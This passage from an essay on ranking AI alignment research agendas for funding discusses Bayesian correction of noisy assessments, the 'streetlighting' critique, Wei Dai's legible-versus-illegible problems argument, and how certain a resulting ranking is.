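Some researchers already think the field picks problems for convenience. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 essay, argues that alignment researchers succeed by tackling easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. The essay calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Others see the shift toward experiments as a reasonable response to how AI developed. But a correction that moves B ahead of A because B is easier to assess looks like a mathematical argument for streetlighting.

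Wei Dai makes a related argument in the 2025 post *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI system while such a problem is obviously unsolved, but they may release one despite an illegible problem. Dai concludes that solving a highly legible problem could have little value, or even do harm by speeding the arrival of advanced AI.

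Dai's argument is about how much the work is worth, whereas the correction concerns how precisely assessors can estimate that worth. The two can vary independently, since leaders may fully understand a problem while assessors have no idea how much a particular agenda would help with it.

If Dai is right, the assessors should lower their estimates for agendas on legible problems, or the funder should lower the prior mean for them. Suppose that in the running example, where A's estimate is 60, B works on a legible problem and the assessors ignored Dai's argument. Subtracting 14 from B's estimate of 50 would lower its corrected estimate to 28, the same as A's. Lowering the prior mean for agendas like B from 20 to 6 would do the same. A larger reduction in either would put A first, so a funder who accepts Dai's argument can rank A first and still use the correction.

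The correction raises noisy estimates that are below the prior mean, so it doesn't always penalize agendas that are hard to assess. But an agenda that nobody can assess at all will almost never rank first, because on all but very short lists there will be good evidence that some other agenda is better than average.

I think that is the right result for a single choice made now, as long as conceptual agendas are no better on average than empirical ones.

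The objection is much stronger against a funder who makes the same choice every year. Money goes to the agendas that are easy to assess, nobody studies the others, and their estimates stay noisy, so they rank low again the next year. The correction is right each year, but the funder ignores what it could learn for later decisions. The calculation of 2.3 for A and 1.6 for B covers only one decision, so it understates the value of learning for a funder who will use the result repeatedly.

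Such a funder could set aside part of the budget to reduce the noise in its estimates of promising conceptual work. A commenter on *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* suggested that the most important illegible problem may be that decision makers don't realize they shouldn't rely only on the problems they can understand. A separate investigation budget would at least keep the funder considering the problems it doesn't understand, even if it rarely changed which agenda ranked first.

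### How sure the new order is

With A back at 60, the corrected estimates are 28 and 35. Publishing only those two figures would make B's lead look more certain than it is. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, use a formula for the chance that one option is better than another when the remaining uncertainties are normal and independent:

chance that B is better = Φ((B's corrected estimate − A's corrected estimate)/√(V_A + V_B))

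Here V is the square of each remaining standard deviation. In the running example, this gives the 73% chance mentioned earlier.

Zhan and colleagues treat a probability above 95% as strong support for a ranking. That standard is sensible for announcing that one method beats another, but a funder who has to choose now shouldn't wait for it. At 73%, B is still the better choice. Gu and Koenker cite a 1950 proof that someone who wants the best of several equally noisy options should take the one with the highest estimate, rather than spread the choice over several because a statistical test couldn't separate them.

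The funder should also report the expected loss from each choice. Compared with choosing while knowing which agenda is better, choosing B loses about 1.9 units on average and choosing A loses about 8.9.

A second pair of assessments might well reverse the new order. If new panels assessed both agendas with as much noise as the first ones and independent errors, their uncorrected estimates would put B ahead of A only about 61% of the time. Similarly, Zhan and colleagues, in one comparison, were almost certain which method was better on average, but a new experiment had only a 72% chance of showing the same winner.

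Their results also show that a high probability can mislead outside the conditions that produced it. They compared six ways of making neural networks report uncertainty, training each on 50 random samples of every training-set size. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, one method had a nearly 100% probability of being better than another when the networks trained on 50 examples, but a 2% probability when they trained on 200. The first figure was calculated correctly but applied only to training on 50 examples.

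The funder's 73% likewise applies only to one prior and one set of noise levels. If conceptual agendas have a spread of 20 instead of 10, the chance that B is better falls to about 38%. A funder who initially considers the two spreads equally likely should put that chance at about 52%. For that funder, learning A's true value before choosing would be worth about 5 units, compared with 1.1 for someone who is sure that the spread is 10.
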